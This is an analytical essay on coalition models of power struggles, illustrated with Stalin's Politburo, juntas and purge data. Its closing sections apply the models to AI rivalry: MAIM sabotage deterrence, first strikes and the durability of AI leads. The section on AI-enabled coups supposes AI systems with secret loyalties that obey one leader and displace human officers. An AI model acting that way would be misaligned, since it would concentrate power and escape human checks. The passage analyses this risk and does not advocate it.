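But mistrust can also make allies try harder. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* finds that allies who may later fight each other commit more resources in advance and rely less on one another, which raises their chance of winning. Weaker allies commit a larger proportion of their resources than stronger ones do. In Esteban and Sákovics's model, allies choose their effort separately for each fight, so they have no reason to build up early for the second. The strength of an alliance against the strongest contender may depend on whether its members can keep the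 resources they build now for a later fight with one another.

### Ceding power to a rival

A contender who expects to lose a fight may offer concessions to avoid it. Polborn and Polborn rule this out, as does the 2008 model, but states have often given up territory to avoid a worse outcome. Two models from 1986 make such transfers part of the struggle.

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986), leaders want more resources but put their country's survival first. Resources also give countries power, and as Bloch describes the model, a group with more than half of the total can take the resources of the rest. The winners absorb what they take, so the total doesn't shrink as it does after each elimination in the 2008 model.

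Suppose A has 3 units, B has 4 and C has 5, and B and C threaten A. A can give C one unit, which leaves the three with 2, 4 and 6. C now holds exactly half of the total, so A and B can't defeat it with the other half. C can't attack them without help, and neither will help, because any gain would take C above half and let it seize everything. The fighting stops, and A survives with 2 units. Bloch notes that, in this model, the only distributions that no group can profitably overturn are those in which one country has exactly half.

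The transfer works without any promise from C to A because it changes what the other contenders are able and willing to do. In the earlier disarmament examples, a strong contender destroyed power to become acceptable to partners, whereas here a threatened contender gives power to one who is already strong.

The strongest contender can use the same method. When A, B and C threaten D, whose power is 10 out of 22, D can give C six units. The powers become 3, 4, 11 and 4, so C holds half the total. D loses most of its power but avoids the exclusion that the 2008 model predicts.

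Niou and Ordeshook have a more general result about survival. They call a system stable if every threat to eliminate a country can be defeated by a counter-threat. A system is stable only if each country belongs to at least one winning coalition that would lose if any one member left. With powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, all four countries meet this condition. D, the country with power 10, can win with any one of the others, and the other three can win together without D.

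Under this condition, the strongest country never disappears. If every member of a winning coalition without it is needed, replacing any one of them with the strongest country gives a coalition that still wins but would lose without the strongest country. The countries at risk are small ones that no winning coalition needs. With powers 1, 3, 4 and 5, for example, any two of the larger three can win without the country with power 1, and adding that country never turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

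Unlike the contenders in the 2008 model, Niou and Ordeshook's countries can respond to a threat by redividing resources, so D can offer resources instead of a promise. The strongest country's survival depends on this option.

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, shows that the outcome depends on timing. While one attacker is fighting the victim, the victim may cede just enough to bring the other attacker to half of the total. This works only if the first attacker can't respond before the transfer is complete. Given time, the first attacker would rather join the victim against the one about to receive half. In the example, B will turn on C if B learns of A's offer early enough.

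An attacker who does most of the fighting has to worry about an ally absorbing the spoils. In Wagner's model, this worry helps weak states stay independent. How much a victim keeps depends on how quickly one attacker can absorb the victim's resources and how quickly the others can change targets. Wagner suggests that the US-Soviet conflict over the division of Germany may be an example.

Wagner finds that systems with two to five states can be stable and that, in a certain sense, three is the most stable number. Among the peaceful distributions, the more stable ones are unequal. He also finds that a system may be less stable when its states are better able to make binding agreements, just as C would lose its place among the three contenders with 3, 4 and 5 if contracts were enforceable. He therefore objects to Riker's theory, which assumes that coalition partners keep their agreements.

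A balance at exactly half is fragile. If A gives C 1.1 units instead of 1, C has 6.1 of the 12 and can take everything, so A must know everyone's power very accurately. The balance also depends on the rule that an attacker needs more than half of all the resources even to defeat one small country. Under Polborn and Polborn's rule, C only has to beat the opponent it attacks. With powers 2, 4 and 6 and m = 2, C can attack B while A waits, and then attack A. C would do so because its chance of winning both fights is 62 per cent, and it has only half the resources at peace.

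In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) conclude from their model only that a balance of power protects every state in at least one abstract world. They compare that world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

### Which side a bystander takes

Besides balancing and bandwagoning, the two options often discussed, weak states can wait, and waiting matters a great deal once a fight has begun.

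In Polborn and Polborn's model, a bystander never joins the stronger of two fighters. A bystander who did so would risk dying in the first fight and, after surviving it, would have to face the stronger fighter. Waiting avoids the first risk and leaves some chance that the weaker fighter wins, which would make the last fight easier. When C attacks the weaker fighter, B, at m = 2, the bystander A has a 30 per cent chance of winning by waiting, 24 per cent by helping B and 21 per cent by helping C. At m = 4, helping B is best, but helping C is still worst.

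How much a bystander balances therefore depends on how strongly power determines who wins. If the weaker side has a fair chance alone, the bystander can save their strength and hope for an upset; otherwise, they have to step in. A sufficiently weak bystander still waits, because they would add little to the fight and risk everything.

The result still allows some alliances with the strongest contender. When m is 2, B agrees to join C against A because B compares that plan with peace. If C were going to attack A regardless, B would do better to wait, with a 46 per cent chance instead of 35. C should therefore ask for B's help before the war and give the impression that it won't attack alone.

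The model also leaves out reasons to support a likely winner. In the model, a bystander can't earn the winner's gratitude or a promise of protection, and the winner attacks neutrals and allies alike. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* finds no uniform preference for either side, and its contenders generally do better to bandwagon with friends and balance with enemies. If A expects D to leave A alone afterwards, A no longer has the main reason to avoid D.

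Polborn and Polborn use the end of the Second Roman Triumvirate to illustrate waiting. Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three rulers, in 36 BC. Mark Antony did not intervene, and Octavian then defeated him. They also suggest that the First World War can be read as a case of forced alliances, in which Serbia and Austria chose to start hostilities, and Russia and Germany, who were less keen to begin a war, joined once it was under way. Both cases fit the model, but Polborn and Polborn chose them as illustrations, and one could find other wars to illustrate other theories.

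Bloch cites a 1980 count by Sabrosky in which only 27 per cent of allies honoured their commitments. Leeds and colleagues later examined the exact terms of the treaties, many of which require help only in particular circumstances, and found that the figure was closer to 75 per cent.

Even the higher figure would weaken a coalition against D. With powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, A, B and C must all fight to outweigh D. If each independently turned up three times in four, all three would be there only 42 per cent of the time. Plotters may be more reliable than treaty partners, since A, B and C want D gone for their own reasons. But with m at 2, each would be tempted to let the others fight first. If A stays at home, B and C have 9 units against D's 10 and win only 45 per cent of the time.

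## Evidence from juntas, politburos and cabinets

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2006), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's revision of their first paper, uses the Soviet Politburo as its main historical example. Politburo members held all the top government posts and decided one another's fate. The party appointed 40 people to the body between 1919 and 1952, 12 of them as non-voting members. By the end of 1952, 28 of the 40 were dead. The Politburo had ordered the execution of 17 of them, two had killed themselves, one had died in prison just after his arrest, and one had been assassinated. Grigory Petrovsky was the only member in those 33 years who left the Politburo and survived.

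These counts support the assumption that losers seldom come back, but they don't show whether strong members ran a greater risk than weak ones. Acemoglu and colleagues use three episodes to address that question. They represent the Politburo by five members with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, with Stalin as the 20. The other four can outweigh Stalin only by acting together, and the member with 10 won't join because the other three would remove him next. If one of the four dies, Stalin can remove the rest. If Stalin dies, the three weakest remove the member with 10.

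In the first episode two members, Mikhail Tomsky and Sergo Ordzhonikidze, killed themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the loss of the member with 5, and count 11 executions of current or former members in less than a year. The dates don't fit very well, because Tomsky died in August 1936 and Ordzhonikidze in February 1937, while several of the executions came in 1939. Tomsky's death was also at least partly a result of the purge, since he shot himself just after the prosecutor announced an investigation into him. In the example, Stalin could now have removed everybody, but in fact he kept Molotov, Voroshilov, Kaganovich and Mikoian in the leadership for about fifteen more years.

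Some of the men who died in 1939 had voted in 1937 to execute Nikolai Bukharin and Aleksei Rykov. Far-sighted members don't help with a purge that makes them the next targets. But if Stalin was already dominant, their votes made no difference, and we can't infer from those votes how far ahead these men looked.

The second episode is a cleaner test because it began with a heart attack, which killed Andrei Zhdanov in 1948, after nine years without an execution in the Politburo. Lavrentii Beria, the longtime police chief, and Georgii Malenkov then had Zhdanov's associates in the government executed. Acemoglu and colleagues concede in a footnote that this may have been a contest between two groups, which would not require anyone to have feared a later purge. In that case, Zhdanov's death would only have determined which group was stronger.

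### The arrest of Beria

In October 1952 Stalin denounced Molotov and Mikoian. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the other leaders resisted him and blocked a trial, as one would expect if it took all of them to restrain Stalin. *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, a history of the power struggles after Stalin and Mao, gives them less credit. Stalin did exclude both men from his new inner leadership, and historians agree that he meant to liquidate the older leaders but died in March 1953 before he could.

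The economists consider Beria the most powerful politician in the country at the time, so he corresponds to the member with 10. His colleagues arrested him within four months and later had him tried and shot. Egorov and Sonin identify the three weaker members as Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin.

Much of the historical record fits this reading. Beria ran the interior ministry, which gave him armed men, informers and files that could ruin his colleagues. Running the nuclear weapons programme also gave him prestige. He tried hard to be liked. He released Molotov's wife from prison the day after Stalin's funeral, proposed that the state build country houses for the leaders, and rang Khrushchev to ask why he hadn't called. His policies differed little from his colleagues', and his most popular reforms only made him look more dangerous to them.

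There is no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup. Molotov later called that charge foolishness, but added, "He was dangerous. And we could not take a risk." The plotters cared about what Beria could do to them, whatever he intended, and friendliness couldn't reduce his power. They also had reason to hurry, because he might soon have been too strong to remove, like D as its power approaches 12. He had threatened to remove Bulganin, the defence minister, and was collecting military information, which looked like a bid for influence over the army.

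The way they removed Beria is harder to fit into the model. Khrushchev believed that if anyone proposed dismissing Beria, Beria's guards would arrest them all. The plotters therefore hid army officers near the meeting room, and on a signal the officers came in and seized him. Two tank divisions moved into the capital, and troops surrounded the ministry's buildings. Malenkov admitted in 1957 that he and Khrushchev had had no force of their own.

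So if power means force, the three weaker members had almost none until the officers agreed to help. Counting the army as part of Bulganin's share is doubtful, because the first marshal the plotters approached refused. The officers who agreed were following the party's leaders, and some had grudges of their own. Marshal Zhukov, whom Beria had once wanted to arrest, said he did the job gladly. Assigning one of these politicians a power of 4 or 5 is partly a guess about whom soldiers would obey on a particular day.

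Not everyone voted with full knowledge of what would follow. One of the arresting officers thought that only Bulganin, Malenkov, Molotov and Khrushchev had known about the arrest beforehand. Mikoian said he had agreed only to move Beria to the oil industry. Khrushchev told others that a coup was coming. The participants' accounts disagree even about who led the plot. According to Malenkov's assistant, Malenkov forced Khrushchev and Bulganin into it by threatening their lives. Beria seems to have been astonished, although in the model the member with 10 can work out what is coming as easily as anyone else.

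Some of the plotters' motives had little to do with whether Beria would win the next power struggle. His files contained evidence of their part in Stalin's repressions, and the older leaders resented him for ignoring their seniority. They could have removed a much weaker man for either reason.

The events after Beria's arrest count against the model more than the arrest itself does. In the model, contenders with powers of 3, 4 and 5 should stay together, but Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955 and his place in the leadership in 1957. Bulganin was out by the end of 1958, which left Khrushchev in charge. Khrushchev had become first secretary of the party in September 1953, and his power presumably grew with the office, which a model with fixed powers leaves out.

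### Trotsky and the men who defeated him

The struggle around Lenin's death in 1924 at first looks like a better case, because its early stages match the {3, 4, 5, 10} example. Leon Trotsky headed the Red Army and, according to *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews 2021), had a strong following. Three other members of the Politburo, Grigory Zinoviev, Lev Kamenev and Stalin, joined forces against him, and in January 1925 he gave up his post as war commissar.

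But the three fell out almost immediately. By the end of 1925 Stalin had allied with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky to defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev, who joined Trotsky in opposition the next year. The party expelled Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev in late 1927. By the end of 1930 Stalin had also driven Bukharin, Tomsky and Rykov out of the Politburo.

Short-sighted contenders would behave this way, and Tullock thought that juntas usually do. Stalin's growing power could also explain it. He controlled party appointments as general secretary, so he was much weaker when Zinoviev and Kamenev took him as a partner in 1923 than when he turned on them two years later. Defeat was also not final at first. Trotsky could still ally with Zinoviev and Kamenev after losing his post, and he kept attacking Stalin from abroad after his deportation. In the 2008 model, an eliminated contender cannot form new alliances.

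Trotsky also may not have been the strongest contender. He commanded the army, but it never intervened in the struggle. If control of appointments gave a contender more power than command of troops, Stalin was the strongest from the start, and the case is not an example of the strongest contender being excluded.

### Whom rulers purge

A researcher who estimates each member's power after seeing who lost can make most purges fit the theory. Data on many regimes are more convincing if the measure of strength comes from before the purge.

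Goldring and Matthews collected data on 572 members of 16 ruling bodies between 1922 and 2020, including the Soviet and Chinese party leaderships, Hitler's cabinets and the Chilean junta. They count members as purged if the regime expelled them from the ruling body and from every other leading post. By this definition, 91 were purged. They use membership at the start of the regime as a proxy for strength. They argue that founding members bargained for their posts from a strong position, filled their departments with their own followers, and knew one another from the fight for power.

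Rulers purged 46 of the 145 founding members (32 per cent) and 45 of the 427 who joined later (11 per cent). The difference is statistically significant, and it remains when any one regime is left out. Founding membership never changes, so purges could not have affected this measure of strength. But the measure is rough, and Beria, for example, counts as one of the weaker members because he joined the Politburo in 1939. Founders may also be at risk however strong they are, because they are present in a regime's earliest years, when it is least settled who rules.

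Goldring and Matthews expected rulers to imprison dangerous colleagues rather than execute them, partly because killing one frightens the rest into plotting. In the same data, half of the purged founders went to prison, compared with 18 per cent of the other purged members. In Equatorial Guinea, Francisco Macías Nguema reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew, the deputy defence minister, overthrew him in 1979 because he feared he would be next.

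*Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) separates the ability to use force from a record of having used it against a ruler. It covers 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that took power through coups between 1948 and 2000. In the table, "armed" members are those who had recently held a leading post in the military or the security forces. The numbers of people are calculated from the published percentages and totals.

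| Member | Number | Purged | Share purged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed, leading role in the coup | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Armed, minor role or none | 114 | 4 | 4% |
| Civilian, leading role in the coup | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Civilian, minor role or none | 84 | 12 | 14% |

Rulers purged 9 per cent of the armed members and 14 per cent of the civilians, so access to force did not by itself put a member at greater risk. But armed members who had led the coup were about five times as likely to be purged as other armed members. Goldring and Matthews suggest that a ruler needs commanders to deal with rebels and foreign enemies, but has reason to fear anyone who has already overthrown a government. Being armed and having led the coup both date from before the purge. However, the comparison is based on 31 purges, and the nine civilian plotters are too few to draw any conclusion from.

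In Iraq, President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr removed the two generals who had led the 1968 coup with him. Saddam Hussein had commanded no significant forces in that coup, and Goldring and Matthews do not class him as a leading plotter. Saddam replaced al-Bakr in 1979.

The Chilean junta of 1973 began with one vote for each commander, unanimous decisions and a rotating chair. Augusto Pinochet, the head of the army and the junta's first chair, pressed the others into dropping the rotation and accepting majority rule. They thereby gave up the veto that might have protected them all. Pinochet, the strongest member, later expelled a dangerous rival, the air force commander Gustavo Leigh, who had begun to work against him.

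Both data sets record whom a ruler removed, but not whether the ruler had been the strongest contender. Someone who lost a succession struggle appears only as another person the winner removed. The data can support the claim that colleagues who threaten a ruler are at risk, but they don't show how often the strongest contender is excluded.

### Rivals who keep their seats

Many regimes include their rivals. Egorov and Sonin cite Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2015), who found that African ruling coalitions are relatively large and represent ethnic groups in proportion to their size. Egorov and Sonin think these findings fit the 2008 model well. Large coalitions do fit it better than they fit Riker's theory, and proportional representation resembles proportional sharing if a group's size is a fair measure of its power.

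The finding doesn't test the model's most distinctive prediction, which is about who is left out. Testing that would require estimating each group's power, working out which coalition the model predicts, and comparing it with the actual cabinet. Broad inclusion may even be hard to reconcile with the model, in which a stable coalition of all groups would become unstable if a single group were added or lost.

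Soldiers are best placed to stage a coup, and they took part in 97 per cent of attempts between 1946 and 2020. Egorov and Sonin report Leon's (2014) finding that military coups are more likely in countries that spend a relatively small share of national income on the armed forces. This suggests that a ruler can pay a dangerous partner to stay loyal, an option the 2008 model excludes by tying shares to power. But some rulers may keep the military budget low because they already expect a coup.

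Losing a post is usually less final than it was in Stalin's Politburo. Baturo and Olar (2026), who study dismissals and reshuffles as well as purges, conclude that autocrats survive through more mundane management of their elites than conflict-centred accounts suggest. Ministers have much less reason to refuse a strong ally if they expect to be moved to another ministry rather than shot.

### Loyalty, timing and factions

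Rulers may get rid of able colleagues because ability makes betrayal easier. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a deputy must judge whether a challenge to the ruler is strong or weak. If the deputy joins a strong challenge, it succeeds and the deputy collects a bribe, but if the challenge is weak, the ruler survives and punishes the deputy. A strong challenge always looks strong, but only a competent deputy can recognise a weak one and avoid joining it.

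A deputy who is worse at judging challenges is more loyal because they are less able to tell when betrayal is safe. Suppose that strong and weak challenges are equally common. A deputy who recognises nine weak challenges out of ten can be 91 per cent sure that a challenge which looks strong is strong, and will defect for any bribe worth more than a tenth of the punishment. A deputy who recognises only two out of ten can be only 56 per cent sure, and will defect only for a bribe worth more than eight tenths of the punishment.

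Some of the Chinese evidence that Egorov and Sonin survey supports this. Bai and Zhou (2019) found that the Cultural Revolution removed the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre people. Mattingly (2022), using 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army, concluded that when the regime worries more about domestic threats than foreign ones, it promotes loyal officers over those with combat experience. But Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) found that the party after Mao avoided the worst of this choice between loyalty and competence through its system of job rotation and promotion.

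This explanation requires a ruler who chooses deputies, and it implies that an able person is dangerous even without followers. It could account for much of what Stalin and Mao did. It explains Beria's removal in June 1953 less well, because no one was in a position to choose a loyal deputy over him and his equals had to act together against him.

Timing may matter as much as the victim's strength. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic logic of elite purges in dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge officers when retaliation is least likely, such as just after taking power in a coup, because the people who installed a ruler seldom try to replace him at once. Sudduth's earlier thesis, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, published under the name Koga, supports this argument with data on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969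 to 2003. It also treats failed coups as an opportunity to purge, because they leave the elite less able to coordinate. However, new rulers may not be safe, since Londregan and Poole (1990) found that a successful coup makes another one more likely for up to six years.

Real rulers have reason to wait for a good moment to purge, because starting a purge can provoke a coup that removes them, as happened in Uganda in 1971 and Pakistan in 1999. The 2008 model omits this risk because a winning coalition in it never fails. If retaliation is the main concern, the strongest subordinates may often be the safest, which would help explain why rulers so rarely purged armed members who had not led the coup. However, Bokobza and colleagues (2022) found that after a failed coup, rulers target high-ranking ministers and those in strategic posts such as defence, while keeping more loyal and longer-serving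 ones. Because a minister's post is known before the purge, this is some of the better evidence that being strong makes a subordinate more likely to be purged.

A third possibility is that factions fight as blocs, as Zhdanov's and Beria's may have done in 1948. An individual's risk then depends more on their faction's strength than on their own. But factions can split. Malenkov sided with Beria against Zhdanov's associates, then helped to arrest Beria in 1953.

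### Putting a number on power

*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016), a review of the field, identifies a lack of commitment and unequal information as the two recurring problems. The 2008 model deals only with the first. The review also describes a model by Svolik in which a ruler's colleagues can't fully observe his actions, and he can gather power at their expense until he rules alone. Stalin's rise in the 1920s seems closer to this model than to the {3, 4, 5, 10} example.

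Gehlbach and colleagues note that in a dictatorship it is often unclear which institutions, or even which leaders, are in charge. Researchers have to rely on what they can observe, such as offices, military careers, founding membership or the size of an ethnic group, and these measures can rank the same people differently. Insiders have the same difficulty. Khrushchev's biographer William Taubman writes that in 1953 virtually no one, at home or abroad, imagined that he could beat his rivals. An observer scoring each leader's power that March would probably have given him one of the lowest scores.

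## What the result implies for a faction that holds the strongest AI

D, the strongest contender in the earlier examples, could stand for a state whose AI is ahead of every other state's, a company ahead of its competitors, or an agency ahead of the rest of its own government. Acemoglu and colleagues built their model to explain ruling groups such as juntas, while the debate about AI rivalry draws mainly on the theory of deterrence. Applying the model to AI is therefore an inference, and so is every conclusion below about A, B, C and D. Their powers are hypothetical and only illustrate the reasoning.

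### Who counts, and what removal would mean

In the models, power is whatever helps a contender remove the others, so the faction with the best AI doesn't necessarily have the most power. A government can close the laboratory with the best AI in the world by sending the police, so the laboratory has little power of its own until its AI can counter the police. The models also require that contenders' power adds up when they join forces. Two states that can each withhold chips or bomb a data centre can do more damage together than either could alone, but combining two second-best AI systems doesn't produce the best one.

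| Contenders | What their power might consist of | How others could remove one | What the loser keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | AI, armed forces, control over chip supplies | Sabotage, war | Usually its territory and army, and the ability to rebuild |
| Companies | AI, computing capacity, money, political support | Exclusion from an agreement, seizure by a government | Nearly everything after exclusion, little after seizure |
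| Factions in one government | AI, loyal troops and officials, legal authority | Dismissal, arrest | Often nothing |

The last column matters because the strongest contender can be an attractive partner when losers keep their power, as in Jandoc's models with equal shares. A company still has its AI and customers if its competitors leave it out of an agreement. The prediction that rivals will exclude the strongest contender therefore fits companies worst and factions within one government best, because an arrest can permanently remove a rival's power.

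The paradox of power also needs at least four contenders, so a race between only the United States and China is a poor example of it.

### On either side of dominance

If factions A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, they exclude a fourth faction, D, whenever its power is between 5 and 12. Being the strongest is dangerous for a faction in that range. But knowing who has the best AI isn't enough to predict exclusion, because the strongest contender is safe in some groups, such as one whose members have powers of 2, 3, 6 and 10.

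Above 12, D might spare the other three out of kindness or because it finds them useful, but nothing in the model gives it a reason to. The result describes only what rivals would do before a faction becomes dominant, if they have time, so it is no safeguard against a faction that already is.

The other three may not have long before D outweighs them combined. If D starts at 10 and its power grows by 5 per cent a month while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent, this takes about nine and a half months. If D's power grows by 10 per cent a month instead, it takes less than three months.

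### AI in place of soldiers and officials

A ruler's power consists largely of other people's obedience. The men who arrested Beria in 1953 depended on army officers who could have refused. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could end this dependence by doing the work of people who might otherwise disobey. They worry about AI systems loyal to the head of a government or company, AI systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to capabilities useful for seizing power.

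In the models' terms, a general with a power of 10 might directly control 4 units, while the other 6 belong to officers who follow orders for now. If the officers refuse, the general is left with 4. If AI replaces them, the general can depend on all 10 units and try to exceed 12 without persuading anybody.

The same change affects people inside the leading faction, which the models treat as a single contender. A company with the strongest AI has executives, engineers and security staff, any of whom can resign or warn outsiders. If the systems come to obey one executive, that person becomes the dominant member and no longer needs the colleagues who helped build them. Those colleagues are then in the same position as A when D proposes a pair. If they look ahead, they should object to systems that answer to one person, even if they want the company to win.

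But a leader who no longer needs soldiers may still need suppliers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide underground. They also think powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Whoever controls those supplies keeps some leverage over the leader until the leader has enough chips or can make its own.

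### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that if a state sees a rival approaching superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking), it will damage the rival's project before it succeeds. The state could start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. A state that expects this response has less reason to seek dominance.

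Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of the proposal depends on the commitment problem that keeps A from joining D. They write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes.

MAIM needs less cooperation than the 2008 model. When D's power is 10, A, B and C can remove it only if all three act, whereas one capable state might be able to disable a data centre by itself. If so, the rivals don't have to trust one another, and D can't save itself by winning one of them over. If every contender could reliably disable every other contender's AI, a lead would be worth much less.

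*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage may not be reliable enough. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, but both projects continued more slowly. *Refining MAIM* reports no scenario in which even military strikes halted AI development, though the number of exercises was small.

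The threat of a delay may be too mild to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed by rivals. Suppose D holds 45 per cent of a prize if peace continues and would get all of it by becoming dominant. If D loses ten percentage points when an attempt fails, the threat deters D only if sabotage works at least 85 per cent of the time. If D loses its whole share, sabotage needs to work only 55 per cent of the time. MIRI likewise concludes that an effective threat would probably have to extend to targets other than the AI project, which would greatly increase the risk of war.

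Both figures assume that D keeps its 45 per cent if it stops racing, but in the coalition model D loses that share because A, B and C gain by removing it whether or not it is racing. A threat of sabotage can't deter a leader who expects to lose everything anyway, so A, B and C must themselves credibly commit to leaving D alone if it holds back. MIRI suggests further research on combining threats with credible assurances of shared benefits, which could address this problem.

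Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a state determined to race. Threats can make the riskiest methods less attractive, and a state that protects its project against sabotage has less to spend on research. If it also rejects inspections and negotiations, its rivals learn something about its intentions.

That protection could make matters worse if it succeeds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, slows both sides, but that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on threatening missile attacks, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

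### Whether rivals would notice in time

In the 2008 model, everyone knows everyone's power. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that real rivals could easily miss a breakthrough or believe in one that hasn't happened. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is harder to detect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. A false alarm could start a war, for instance if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service and the United States took them for a superintelligence project.

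States also need to agree on what they are looking for. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an article by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists unclear red lines and limited visibility among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is a large fleet of AI systems developing the next generation of AI without human help. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, but report David Abecassis's view that the gap could be days or weeks. MIRI adds that AI's contribution to research grows gradually, so no single step may clearly justify an attack.

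Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it could detect only with the inspections it is demanding.

Uncertainty can justify an attack even when a breakthrough is unlikely. Suppose B has 25 per cent of the prize and could certainly stop D by attacking, but would lose a fifth of its own share. Attacking leaves B with 20 per cent whether or not D would have become dominant. Waiting leaves B with 25 per cent if D does not become dominant and nothing if it does. B should therefore attack once the chance of D becoming dominant exceeds one in five, even though at that threshold four out of five such attacks would be against a D that would not have become dominant.

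### How long leads last

The research organisation Epoch AI combines test results into an index of language-model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

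Countries have kept their positions longer than individual models have. In Epoch AI's comparison of models released up to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. In a later Epoch AI table, which covers models up to June 2026, the highest American score is 161.3 and the highest Chinese score is 153.2. The Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, came out in May 2026, six months after Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro passed the same level. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress.

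Not everyone finds a gap that large. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index describes the gap between the two countries as "effectively closed". According to the index, American and Chinese models have traded the lead since early 2025, and the top American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. A small difference in score can take months to make up, but the two sources still disagree about whether China has ever led.

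Followers can also get recent capabilities without building them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. These models are an inexpensive source of power for a weak contender, though running one on a large scale still takes a lot of hardware.

If a company leads for only seven weeks, its competitors have little reason to organise against it, since the lead will probably pass to someone else before they have finished. Each may also expect to lead at some point, and so prefer rules that don't punish the leader. States have more time and more reason to organise against a leader than companies do.

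These figures come from test scores, which can't show whether a lead in AI outweighs an army. They also describe progress so far, which may be a poor guide to what happens once AI systems can do AI research alone. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could get decisively ahead when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI doing its own research could change this, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If so, a seven-month lead could be enough to get decisively ahead.

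### Racing or striking first

A leader that expects exclusion has nothing to lose by racing for dominance, unless it can credibly disarm. A faction with the strongest AI may find that difficult, because it would still know how to rebuild the system after giving it up.

D's growth also shortens the time its rivals have to check their evidence. Arnold, in the AI Frontiers article, describes a spiral in which each side expects an attack if it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. Defensive measures can also prompt a first strike. If D hardens its data centres, A, B and C will lose their means of stopping it, which gives them a reason to act before the work is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

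D might target the weakest contender, A, in a surprise attack. If D's AI could disable A's forces without warning, B and C would have 9 units left against D's 10, and D would be dominant. If D had only 8 units, it would have to disable C instead. The rules of the 2008 model prevent such an attack because D needs a majority to remove anyone, but a cyberattack doesn't need a vote. A coalition against a leader with 10 units therefore has to protect its weakest member, even though that member may have no AI programme worth attacking for its own sake.

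Weaker contenders also have reasons to strike early. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Such a country has little to gain from waiting if it expects to fall further behind.

### What could make a leader's promise binding

D might promise not to develop its AI beyond a certain level. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification and AI-assisted inspections of data centres as ways to check this. MIRI would prefer limits at an earlier stage, on advanced chip manufacturing or large concentrations of computing power, because those are easier to monitor. It accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

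Inspections reveal what D is doing but don't stop it. A promise binds D only while the others can still punish a breach, so they have to act early enough to do so. Suppose D gains 7 per cent a month on the others, who need three months to agree and act. They must start before D reaches about 9.8, because three months later it would reach 12 and become dominant. The faster D can grow, the stronger the case for MIRI's earlier limits.

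D could also share ownership of its AI. Access through D's servers would do little to reassure the others, since D could switch it off. A copy of the system is harder to take back, like the irreversible transfers of power discussed earlier. If copies raise B's power from 4 to 5 and C's from 5 to 6, B and C together have 11 units, more than D's 10, so they can safely rule with D.

B and C would still prefer A. The copies remove their fear of D, but D still takes a larger share. With A, B gets 5/14 of the prize and C gets 6/14. To match that, D would have to bind itself to take only A's share of 3/14, or about 21 per cent. Shared ownership would therefore have to cover both control of the AI and the income from it, and an outside party would have to enforce the division of income.

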